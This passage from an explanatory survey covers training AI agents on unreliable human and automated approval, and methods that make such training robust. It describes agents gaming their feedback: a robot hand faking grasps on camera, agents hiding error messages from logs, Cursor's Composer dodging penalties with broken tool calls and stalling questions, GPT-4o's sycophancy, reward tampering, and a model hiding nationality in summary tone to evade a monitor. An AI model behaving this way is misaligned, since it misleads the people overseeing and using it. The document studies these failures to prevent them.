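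Paid annotators are a more natural case. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to give workers more influence or pay in the long run if they answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions older schemes for questions whose answers nobody can check, including some that pay people when their answers agree. A scheme that pays for agreement would also pay two annotators who both approve the same teetering book.

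### Deliberate sabotage

Guarding against someone who wants the robot to fail requires a different approach, because a strategyproof rule only makes honesty the best way for people to get what they want. Research on *poisoned* labels therefore usually assumes that an attacker controls a limited share of the data, and looks for training methods that limit the damage. Some of the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues cite deal with reversed preferences, and another also allows for altered recordings of the agent's behaviour. The danger can be greater than the attacker's overall share suggests. If only 2% of the photographs show teetering books, an attacker with 2% of the labels could in principle control every label on those photographs, causing a patterned error even though the other 98% of the labels were honest.

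## What if the agent can influence the answers it gets?

Researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by training it on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. For each pair, people chose the clip that came closer to the goal. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. Dharna, Lu and colleagues explain in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that people saw the scene from a single angle. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

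The agent didn't need any concept of cameras or people to learn this. Its hand probably passed in front of the object by accident early in training, and people preferred some of those clips. Training then made the movement more common. The movement also takes much less fine control than a real grasp.

Paying closer attention would not have helped the judges much. Suppose they had answered yes or no to single pictures, and a real grasp and a fake one looked identical. They would approve both equally often, so for those two results 1 − m = a and J = 0. Automatic checkers also have exploitable errors, but here the policy produces the evidence that the judge relies on.

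### Judging from a log file

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of judges who see only part of what happened. In their model, the person sees an observation o, such as a log file, and has a belief B(s | o) about how likely each course of events s is, given that observation. The person then rates the observation by the average value of what might have happened:

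judged value of o = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

where G(s) is the true value of s and the sum covers every course of events the person considers possible. An agent trained on these ratings maximises the judged value, which can be higher than the true value (an overestimate) or lower (an underestimate).

Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

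- *deceptive inflation*: the judged value is higher, and the person overestimates the agent more
- *overjustification*: the true value is lower, and the person underestimates the agent less

An agent that overjustifies gives up real value to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

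They prove that if training leads to a policy that is not truly best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same observation. A policy's judged value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The trained policy has a higher judged value and a lower true value than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. It must therefore have a higher average overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, a lower average underestimate, which is overjustification, or both.

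#### An agent that hides its errors

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card. The person sees only the log. A successful installation always appears there, but the agent can add an instruction that hides error messages if the installation fails. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person assigns probability h to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − h to it never having tried.

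Measured from the value of stopping after the driver, and with a penalty of 1 for hiding an error, the outcomes are:

| What happened | True value | Judged value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped after the driver | 0 | −6h |
| CUDA failed and the log shows it | −5 | −5 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid it | −6 | −6h |

Hiding a failure raises the judged value if 6h is less than 5, which means h is below 5/6. A person who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure therefore still teaches the agent to conceal failures. The judged value is −4.8 if the agent hides the failure and −5 if it doesn't.

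More suspicion stops the hiding but can cause a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose the installation fails nine times out of ten, so the agent should stop after the driver. Like hiding, stopping leaves a silent log, which has a judged value of −5.4 at h = 0.9. If the agent tries the installation openly, failures lower the judged value by only 4.5 on average. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to avoid leaving a silent log.

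In another example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent requests a long log that the person doesn't want to read. The agent skips the installation and gets credit for it anyway if the person is trusting, but produces the log if the person is distrustful.

One response is to include the person's beliefs in the training calculation. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases with an artificial judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training failed in all four, while the corrected version found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. In the remaining case, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has turned off error messages, so the ratings couldn't show which the person preferred.

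Real people's beliefs are much harder to specify. The theory also leaves out agents that write their own reports. A coding agent that tells its user "all tests pass" influences the user's beliefs more directly than one that only affects a log.

### Choosing between a lenient and a strict judge

An agent can also influence its answers by choosing whom to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* analyses agents that learn their goal while pursuing it, and its example of a child with two parents applies equally well to a robot with two judges.

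Suppose a lenient judge accepts a book anywhere on the shelf, and a strict judge accepts only a book standing upright in a slot. The robot treats the first answer it gets as settling what the goal is. Meeting the lenient standard is easy and earns 10, while meeting the strict one is hard and earns 1.

The learning process is *unriggable* if the robot's expected goal is the same whatever policy it follows, and *riggable* otherwise. It is *uninfluenceable* if the answers only reveal a fact about the world that the robot's actions can't change. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true:

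| What the robot knows about judges A and B | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but it doesn't know on which standard | No | No |
| Each is lenient with probability one half, independently | No | Yes |
| A is lenient and B is strict | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, each judge has a 50% chance of giving a lenient answer, so the robot can't expect to gain by choosing one over the other. But when the judges disagree, the robot's choice of judge still determines its goal.

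In the third row, the robot asks A and earns 10 instead of 1. It would do so even if asking A reduced the reward by 1 under both standards, because 9 is still more than 1. It would then be choosing an action that is worse by both standards, just so that the lenient one applies. The researchers prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never gives up reward in this way, whereas any riggable process can lead an agent to do so for some change to the rewards attached to the possible goals.

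An agent can also avoid asking. In one simulation, the agent is a child choosing a career, and both parents would have told it to pursue the harder one. It asked neither of them, so it stayed undecided between the two goals and chose the easy career. The agent valued this at 4.9. By both parents' standard, it scored −0.1 when it could have scored 0.9. The earlier formula for the value of a question doesn't account for this, because it assumes that an answer helps the agent reach a goal that is already fixed.

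An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can press a button that makes it earn the reward if the other side wins instead. Its chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it presses the button, so the process is unriggable. The program still presses the button, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

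The proposed remedy defines the goal by what would have happened under a fixed policy. For the two judges, the instruction could be "aim for whatever B would have said if you had gone straight to B". The robot could still ask A, but A's answer would be evidence about the goal only insofar as it helps predict B's. In the simulations, agents with this kind of instruction didn't avoid questions or ask pointless ones.

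Someone has to decide in advance whose answer counts and define precisely what qualifies as asking. The researchers also warn that if people can change the learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process can still teach the wrong goal. For example, if the instruction names the lenient judge, the robot will learn the lenient standard without influencing anything.

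### Products trained on users' reactions

The agents in those simulations planned around how they would learn. Repeated training can produce similar behaviour even if nobody designs the agent to plan this way, as happened with the coding agent that Cursor retrains on its users' responses.

Cursor's agent, Composer, calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with a broken tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. In a hypothetical case where a good edit earns 1 and a bad one earns −1, attempting an edit with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

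A later problem was harder to define as an error. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were presumably useful, because Cursor does want the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But unlike the bookshelf robot, Composer effectively faced no penalty however many questions it asked, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

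In both cases, Composer influenced which of its attempts users judged. The users' judgments may have been accurate, but the ones that reached the training program were no longer a fair sample.

Jackson and colleagues argue that an agent is less likely to get away with this sort of exploit in a live product than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will notice. That seems right for broken tool calls, but it is less reassuring when the exploit is something users like.

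#### When users like the wrong answer

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

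This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report a test that isolated the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which can make sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

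User feedback also played a part in the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the positive results. It began restoring the previous version within three days of completing the release.

The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the training. If people rate flattery highly, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in both. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over concerns about behaviour even when user trials look good.

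A thumbs-up is also not quite confirmation that the goal was reached, since a person may give it because the answer was correct or because it was pleasant to read. Training on the rating gives an agent no incentive to favour correct answers when pleasant ones are easier to produce.

### Approving actions instead of results

The robot hand and GPT-4o received their feedback after acting, so their actions could affect the judgment. The main response is to have people judge actions before the agent takes them. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which estimate how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimated rating.

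This changes the incentive to deceive. Someone who sees the final picture may approve of the robot hand, but would presumably say no if asked whether the hand should move in front of the camera to look as if it were grasping something. The agent gets no credit for the approval the trick would later have won.

Christiano also expects such agents to fail more gently. If the overseer rates everything carelessly, the agent will do careless work, but it won't pursue a distorted version of the overseer's goals. The overseer would probably notice the problem and could correct it, unless they had approved of actions that concealed it.

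Telling an agent only whether its action was the best one is risky, at least when the overseer has information that the agent lacks. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer says yes to the best action and no to all others, crossing has a 99% chance of a yes, so the agent crosses, however terrible a collapse would be. The overseer could avoid this by rating a crossing that ends in collapse far below a needless detour, or by judging the action on what the agent knew.

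### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Approval of actions still has to reach the training program, and the agent may be able to interfere with it on the way. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a way to remove the benefit of doing so. At each step:

1. The agent draws an action a from its policy and takes it.
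2. It separately draws another action k from the same policy and asks the person about k.
3. The training program uses the answer to make k more or less likely. It doesn't use the answer to adjust a.

Suppose the robot can either shelve a book or press a button that adds 10 to whatever score the program records. Shelving the book has a true approval of 1, and pressing the button has a true approval of 0. If the robot always gets feedback on the action it took, pressing the button earns 10 and shelving earns 1, so it learns to press the button.

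With decoupled approval, a robot that shelves half the time and presses the button half the time adds an average of 5 to every answer, whichever action the question is about. Answers about shelving then average 6, and answers about the button average 5. Shelving keeps its lead of 1, so training still favours it.

The general proof has the same structure. The update for k is proportional to

(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)

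where δ(s, k) is the person's true approval of k in state s, c is the amount that tampering adds, and the last factor is the direction that makes k more likely. Because the agent draws k independently of a, c is independent of k. The average of ∇ log π(k | s) over all the actions the policy might draw is zero, since making some actions more likely has to make others less likely. The term with c therefore averages out, and the expected update is the same as without tampering.

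Yes-or-no answers don't fit this exactly, because tampering can't add 10 to a yes. Suppose instead that the robot tampers in a share t of steps, and every answer in those steps arrives as a yes. The approval rate for good actions then exceeds the rate for bad ones by (1 − t)J. Learning is slower but still goes in the right direction, as long as J is positive and the robot doesn't tamper in every step.

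The method relies on tampering affecting the answers to all questions equally. This assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise their own approval. For example, a message might persuade the user that such messages are helpful. Suppose sending the message raises its approval by 10, and an honest alternative has a true lead of 1. If the agent sends the message in a share t of steps, its approval rises by 10t on average, so it overtakes the honest alternative once t exceeds 0.1. The method may therefore still work while such actions are rare, as Uesato and colleagues suspect, but it could fail once they become common.

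#### How well decoupling worked

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each feedback score as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can change the score by moving them. The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task, not from people, and this approval didn't take tampering into account.

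| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the drop in tampering came from using approval, even without decoupling. The approval agents were trained to maximise only the approval for the current step, so they didn't go out of their way to reach the blocks, although they still moved them if they passed by. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, bringing it down to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling lowered tampering from 26% to 12%.

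The detector seemed accurate when the researchers tested it on an agent that had not trained against it. The agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling makes the person's job harder, because they have to judge an action the agent never took and imagine what it would have led to. The proof also assumes they do this accurately.

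### Planning only as far as the judge can see

A single approved action may be harmless in itself and still prepare the way for a trick later on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for looking. (The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.) Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the sum of all later rewards:

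r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA adjusts the first action to increase only

r₁ + A₁

where A₁ is the overseer's judgment of how useful that action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step. It gains nothing by setting up a future trick, because the later reward has no effect on the training of the earlier action.

The researchers tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, with feedback from programs and other language models instead of people. In one task, the model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, which made it easy for its own code to pass. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on a hidden set of proper tests.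 With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better, although both methods used the same feedback.

In a second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's doubtfully. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality found almost none. The MONA version scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its performance.

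#### Approval must not depend on results

MONA's protection disappears if the overseer waits to see what happens before giving approval. In a variation on the loan task, approval depended on whether a separate, frozen model made the correct loan decision from the summary. The model being trained again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, this time for the frozen model to pick up.

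This is awkward for learning from approval of results, where all the information comes from the person looking at the outcome. The bookshelf owner knows a book is on the shelf because they can see it there. Under MONA, the owner would have to approve each movement based on whether it seemed likely to help.

MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step. A sycophantic reply earns its approval immediately, so MONA would not have prevented OpenAI's problem. Farquhar and colleagues note that others have proposed the opposite remedy for sycophancy, showing people the simulated consequences of a reply before they rate it. This could make single replies more honest, but it brings back feedback on outcomes, which an agent could exploit with a longer plan. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to judge by foresight and to use other methods against single-step tricks.

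How much MONA prevents therefore depends on what counts as a step. If each step is a small movement of the robot hand, a person can reject a movement that blocks the camera. If a step is a whole attempt that the person sees from only one angle, the hand can still fool them within that step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that people can judge accurately.

### When the judge can't follow the plan

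In 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes revisited Christiano's idea and described two difficulties that Abram Demski had raised in 2018. First, no person can review everything a capable agent considers. Byrnes estimates that one human thinks of several plans per second, or millions per year, and an AI's plans may not be in a form that people can read. The agent would therefore need a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute will sometimes be wrong.

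As with the goal model, an agent that searches through many plans for the one with the highest predicted approval will tend to find plans whose predicted approval is too high. Decoupling doesn't help, because the error is in the prediction and doesn't come from tampering.

One answer is to ask people about fewer, larger decisions. Uesato and colleagues suggest that approval would work best for high-level actions, such as instructions to a simpler controller, though one such action could then contain a whole sequence of tampering. Christiano proposes strengthening the overseer along with the agent, using earlier AI systems to help people judge later ones. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods for doing this would ever produce very powerful AI.

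Byrnes thinks the underlying idea may still be worth saving, because people sometimes behave this way. Someone who admires an honest friend may take pride in being honest too. They would like the friend's approval, but they wouldn't trick the friend into thinking them honest, because they can imagine how appalled the friend would be by the plan. They judge the plan by this imagined reaction before the real friend sees any result. The example suggests that a capable mind can have such a motive, but it doesn't show how to build such a mind, and Byrnes doesn't claim to know how. It also offers no obvious way to correct the imagined friend's standards if they drift from the real friend's, or from what is good.

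The second difficulty is that an overseer, or a learned imitation of one, can't usefully rate a plan they don't understand. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers a physical process no human has heard of. An overseer who rejects everything unfamiliar keeps the agent from getting far beyond what people already know, while one who approves it on trust provides little oversight.

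Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this drawback. Their example is Move 37, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on experts' approval would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA can still produce agents that outperform people, since a person may recognise a good step that they would not have thought of. But MONA can't teach a step whose value no one can see beforehand.

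Surprising moves are unusually easy to judge in Go because the rules determine who won. When the measure of success is unreliable, a surprising plan that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit an error. Suppose a plan that people can't follow gains 1 if it is good and loses 9 if it isn't. By the earlier threshold formula, rejecting all such plans is a mistake only if more than 90% of them are good. If the agent has searched hard for high scores on a faulty measure, the share of good plans may be much lower. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the danger was still small enough that developers didn't need MONA, and advised them to improve monitoring first.

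A compromise is to let training look a few steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it saw a box go in, so an agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Agents trained to look far ahead did this. Agents trained with MONA didn't, but they needed accurate approval to complete the task. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to succeed. Because they already knew the agent might block the camera, they could find a range that was long enough for it to solve the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera, even with a lot of noise.

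## Which methods make learning robust to unreliable answers?

Decoupled approval and MONA change what people judge. Most other methods keep the yes-or-no answers and change how the training program uses them. Each relies on an assumption about the errors in those answers, and can be useless or harmful if the errors follow a different pattern.

### Correcting the reward

The simplest assumption is that errors are random and the designer knows both error rates. The program can then replace each answer y (1 for a yes, 0 for a no) with

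corrected reward = (y − a)/J

Suppose a = 0.2 and m = 0.1, so J = 0.7. A yes then gives a reward of 0.8/0.7 = 1.14, and a no gives −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. A success gets a yes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. A failure gets a yes 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. These averages equal the rewards that perfect answers would give.

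Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted this correction from research on mislabelled training data. The average is right at any positive J, but individual rewards become much noisier as J shrinks:

| a and m | J | A yes counts | A no counts | Variance of one corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 |
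| 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 |

To estimate the value of one result with a standard error of 0.1, the robot would need about 14 independent answers in the top row and about 2,500 in the bottom row. Wang and colleagues prove a similar relationship for a whole task, where the number of samples that guarantees a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to 1/J². The robot needs more samples because the answers contain less information. The correction doesn't add to that need, since dividing by J magnifies the signal and the noise equally.

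#### A test on computer-use agents

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested the correction on an agent that operates a computer by clicking, typing and scrolling. A vision-language model provided the labels instead of people, judging from the final screenshot and the instruction whether the agent had completed the task.

The researchers wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on macOS, Windows and Linux. They set aside 20 of each 60 for calibration, meaning that they compared the judge's answers with the true outcomes to estimate a and m for each operating system. The agent trained on the rest, along with tasks from other datasets. These are its success rates on three separate benchmarks:

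| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw answers | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected answers | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One agent per system, raw answers | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One agent per system, corrected answers | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

With one agent per system, training on corrected answers raised success by an average of 12.6 percentage points over no training and 5.1 points over training on raw answers. With one agent for all systems, correction added only 1.6 points. The results have no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

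#### Why does correction help at all?

It's surprising that correction made any difference. With one fixed pair of error rates, a policy that succeeds in a share q of its attempts receives an average reward of a + Jq from raw answers and q from corrected ones, so the same policy ranks highest in both cases. Sumyk and Kosovan themselves note that shifting and rescaling the reward shouldn't matter on average.

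Correcting the answers can matter when error rates differ between systems. Suppose J is 0.8 on one system and 0.2 on another, and a change to the policy raises success by 3 points on the first and lowers it by 10 on the second. The change scores as an improvement on raw answers, because 0.8 × 3 is more than 0.2 × 10. It scores as a loss on corrected answers, which give both systems equal weight. But this difference in weighting can't explain the largest gains in the study, which came from agents that each trained on a single system.

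Correction can also change the ranking when attempts differ in length. Many algorithms *discount* later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.99 for each step. With a = 0.2 and J = 0.7, an agent that gives up after 5 steps earns an average of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 from false approvals. An agent that works for 100 steps and succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.37 × 0.41 = 0.15, so training on raw answers favors giving up. After correction, the quick failure earns an average of 0 and the longer attempt earns 0.11.

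If a person or program answers at every step instead, using the raw answers as rewards encourages dawdling. On average, a robot that wanders for 100 steps without success gets 20 false approvals, while one that shelves the book on the tenth step, ending the attempt, gets about 2.7 approvals in total. Correction removes this incentive too.

Finally, correction changes the size of each update. Dividing by J = 0.5 doubles the difference between a yes and a no, which has much the same effect as a larger step size unless the training program rescales rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters when training penalises a language model for moving away from its starting point. Random errors multiply the push toward correct answers by J but leave the penalty unchanged. Correction restores the balance between the two, as would multiplying the penalty's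 weight by J.

The standard form of GRPO cancels a plain correction when it adjusts the scores within each group. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore changed the divisor in that step to an estimate of the standard deviation that perfect labels would have given. They tested this on school maths problems, with labels from a learned reward model. A small Qwen model solved 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the plain correction and 79.1% with the new divisor.

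They interpret the drop to 72.8% as evidence that the method needs both parts. But under their theory, the plain correction should have had no effect, so the 3.7-point drop is probably due to chance or an implementation detail. The drop is larger than the full method's 2.6-point gain. Their largest gain with a real reward model was 6.7 points, for a small Llama model trained with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

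#### Getting the error rates right

The designer needs examples with known outcomes to measure a and m. If a = 0.2 and m = 0.1, and the bookshelf owner judges 100 known successes and 100 known failures, the estimate of J will usually be within about 0.1 of the true value.

The kind of failures the owner sees may matter more than the number. El Mansouri and colleagues made their incorrect maths answers by changing numbers in correct ones, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Similarly, an owner tested only on books lying on the floor would seem to have a false approval rate near zero, but would still approve a teetering book.

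Error rates can also change as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi describe an automatic checker whose false approval rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model producing the answers became stronger. A correction calibrated on the weaker model's answers would be badly wrong for the stronger model's.

Even an accurate average doesn't help when errors follow a pattern. If the owner's only mistake is to approve teetering books, then m = 0 and a corrected yes counts as exactly 1, so leaving a book on the front edge still earns as much as shelving it.

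In experiments, correction has had mixed results when errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that one version raised a language model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker rejected correct answers because of their format. That version needs only the false rejection rate, which it estimates by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second checker. The same type of correction failed when the wrong labels matched the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

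### Filtering suspect labels

A program can try to identify the wrong answers instead of correcting every answer by the same formula. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) compares correction with a method that trains only on verdicts that meet a reliability standard fixed in advance. The verdicts came from automatic checkers with several kinds of error. The selective method used about 40% of the verdicts, while correction used more than 80%, but the selective method's accuracy was 1.6 to 2.0 points higher. Both methods did worst when two checkers made related mistakes.

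Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, developed a filter for feedback in which a teacher approves or disapproves of individual actions. It works with Deep COACH, a neural-network version of the COACH algorithm:

1. A classifier learns from a small set of correct labels to predict whether the teacher would approve of an action.
2. For each new batch of labels, the program computes the cross-entropy penalty of every label. A high penalty means that the label surprises the classifier.
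3. If the designer expects 30% of labels to be wrong, the program keeps the 70% that are least surprising.
4. It reverses a preset share of the labels, starting with the most surprising, on the assumption that they are wrong.
5. The policy and the classifier both train on the kept and reversed labels.

Step 5 keeps the classifier up to date as the agent reaches new situations. In a pole-balancing task with 30% of labels wrong, a version without reversals raised the share of correct labels in its training data to about 95%. When the classifier stopped learning after step 1, that share fell during training.

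With 30% or 40% of labels wrong, the full method outperformed Deep COACH on pole balancing, a key-and-door puzzle and a simulated moon landing. At 40%, though, its score on the moon landing was too low to count as a success. The advantage depended on labels being scarce. With unlimited labels, plain Deep COACH eventually learned to balance the pole even with 40% of them wrong, because random errors average out.

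A program simulated the teacher in these experiments, and its errors were equally likely for good and bad actions. The filter was also given the error rate in advance and, in the main tests, started with correct labels. In pole balancing, the filter needed about 25 to 40 correct starting labels, depending on the error rate and the version. When the starting labels had errors, it still worked well at error rates of 10% and 20%, but its performance began to drop at 30%.

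When the owner's errors follow a pattern, this kind of filter can remove or change correct labels. Suppose the owner approves nine in ten photographs of teetering books, and the starting set contains no such photographs. The classifier learns to predict approval, so the occasional correct rejection conflicts with its prediction. The filter may then discard that rejection or change it to an approval, making the robot more certain of the mistake than the owner was.

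*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME, a leading filter for wrong answers, on errors that follow a pattern. A program compared pairs of clips of simulated robots, and its mistakes depended on features such as how similar the clips were. In some settings RIME did much worse than it had with random errors, and algorithms with no filter outperformed it in most settings. On a walking task, however, RIME coped better with mistakes linked to the force in the robot's joints than with random ones.

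### When error rates vary by example

A filter either keeps or discards each label. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead estimate two error rates for each example, a(x) and m(x), using a few labels known to be correct. Their method is for training reward models, which predict how good a chatbot's answer is.

A network first guesses the two error rates for every example. The program uses them to correct each noisy label with the same formula as before:

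(y − a(x)) / (1 − a(x) − m(x))

It then compares the corrected examples with the clean ones using *optimal transport*, which measures how different two collections are by matching their members so that the total difference between matched members is as small as possible. The difference between two examples is small if both their texts and their labels are similar. The network adjusts its guesses to reduce the total, so if similar texts have different labels in the two collections, it learns that those labels are unreliable.

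Once the program has estimated the error rates, it trains the reward model with a corrected penalty. If L₁ is the usual penalty when the label is yes and L₀ is the penalty when it is no, the penalty for an observed yes becomes

[(1 − a(x)) L₁ − m(x) L₀] / (1 − a(x) − m(x))

with a matching formula for a no. If the estimated rates are right, the average penalty is the same as with perfect labels.

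The researchers took three collections of rated chatbot answers, converted the ratings to yes-or-no labels, and treated these as correct. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and reversed some of the others, with a probability that varied by example. The table shows how well the reward models predicted the correct labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

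| Data | No correction | Same error rate for every example | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The version in the middle column also assumed that false approvals and false rejections were equally common, so some of CleanRM's advantage may come from giving the two errors separate rates rather than from letting those rates vary by example. CleanRM also beat the best of 20 other methods on this measure, by 0.01 to 0.05.

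Better reward models also led to better policies. A Qwen model trained with CleanRM's rewards scored 0.794 on a safety test, compared with 0.749 for the strongest alternative tested and 0.665 without correction.

This approach could help the bookshelf robot if the owner sometimes notices that a book is teetering. If a(x) = 0.9 and m(x) = 0 for photographs of teetering books, a yes counts 1 and a no counts −9, so the average reward is 0. But the method depends heavily on the rare rejections. If a(x) = 1, there are no rejections and the formula divides by zero, so only the clean labels can show that the book isn't safe.

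The examples with clean labels also have to include the relevant mistake. If 2% of photographs show teetering books, a random set of 50 photographs with clean labels has a 36% chance of including none of them.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

If nobody can supply correct labels, the pattern of agreement between several judges can still reveal how reliable each one is. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to do this for medical observers, which researchers now use widely for labels from online workers. It alternates between two estimates:

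1. Start with a rough probability of success for each result, such as the share of judges who said yes.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and estimate each judge's a and m.
3. Recalculate each result's probability with the odds rule, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

A small case shows why agreement is informative. Suppose three judges label many photographs, half of which show successes. Each judge has equal rates of false approval and false rejection, and their errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which works out to

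J₁ × J₂ = 2 × (share of photographs they agree on) − 1

If Ada agrees with Bo on 68% of photographs and with Cy on 68%, while Bo and Cy agree on 58%, the products of each pair's J values are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.16. The only solution in which the judges do better than chance is J = 0.9 for Ada and 0.4 for each of the others, so Ada is right 95% of the time and Bo and Cy are each right 70%.

Nobody had to know which photographs showed successes. The result also changes some decisions. If Ada says yes and the other two say no, a majority vote rejects the photograph, but the odds rule gives a 78% probability of success. It multiplies the odds by 19 for Ada's yes and divides them by 2.33 for each no.

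#### When judges share mistakes

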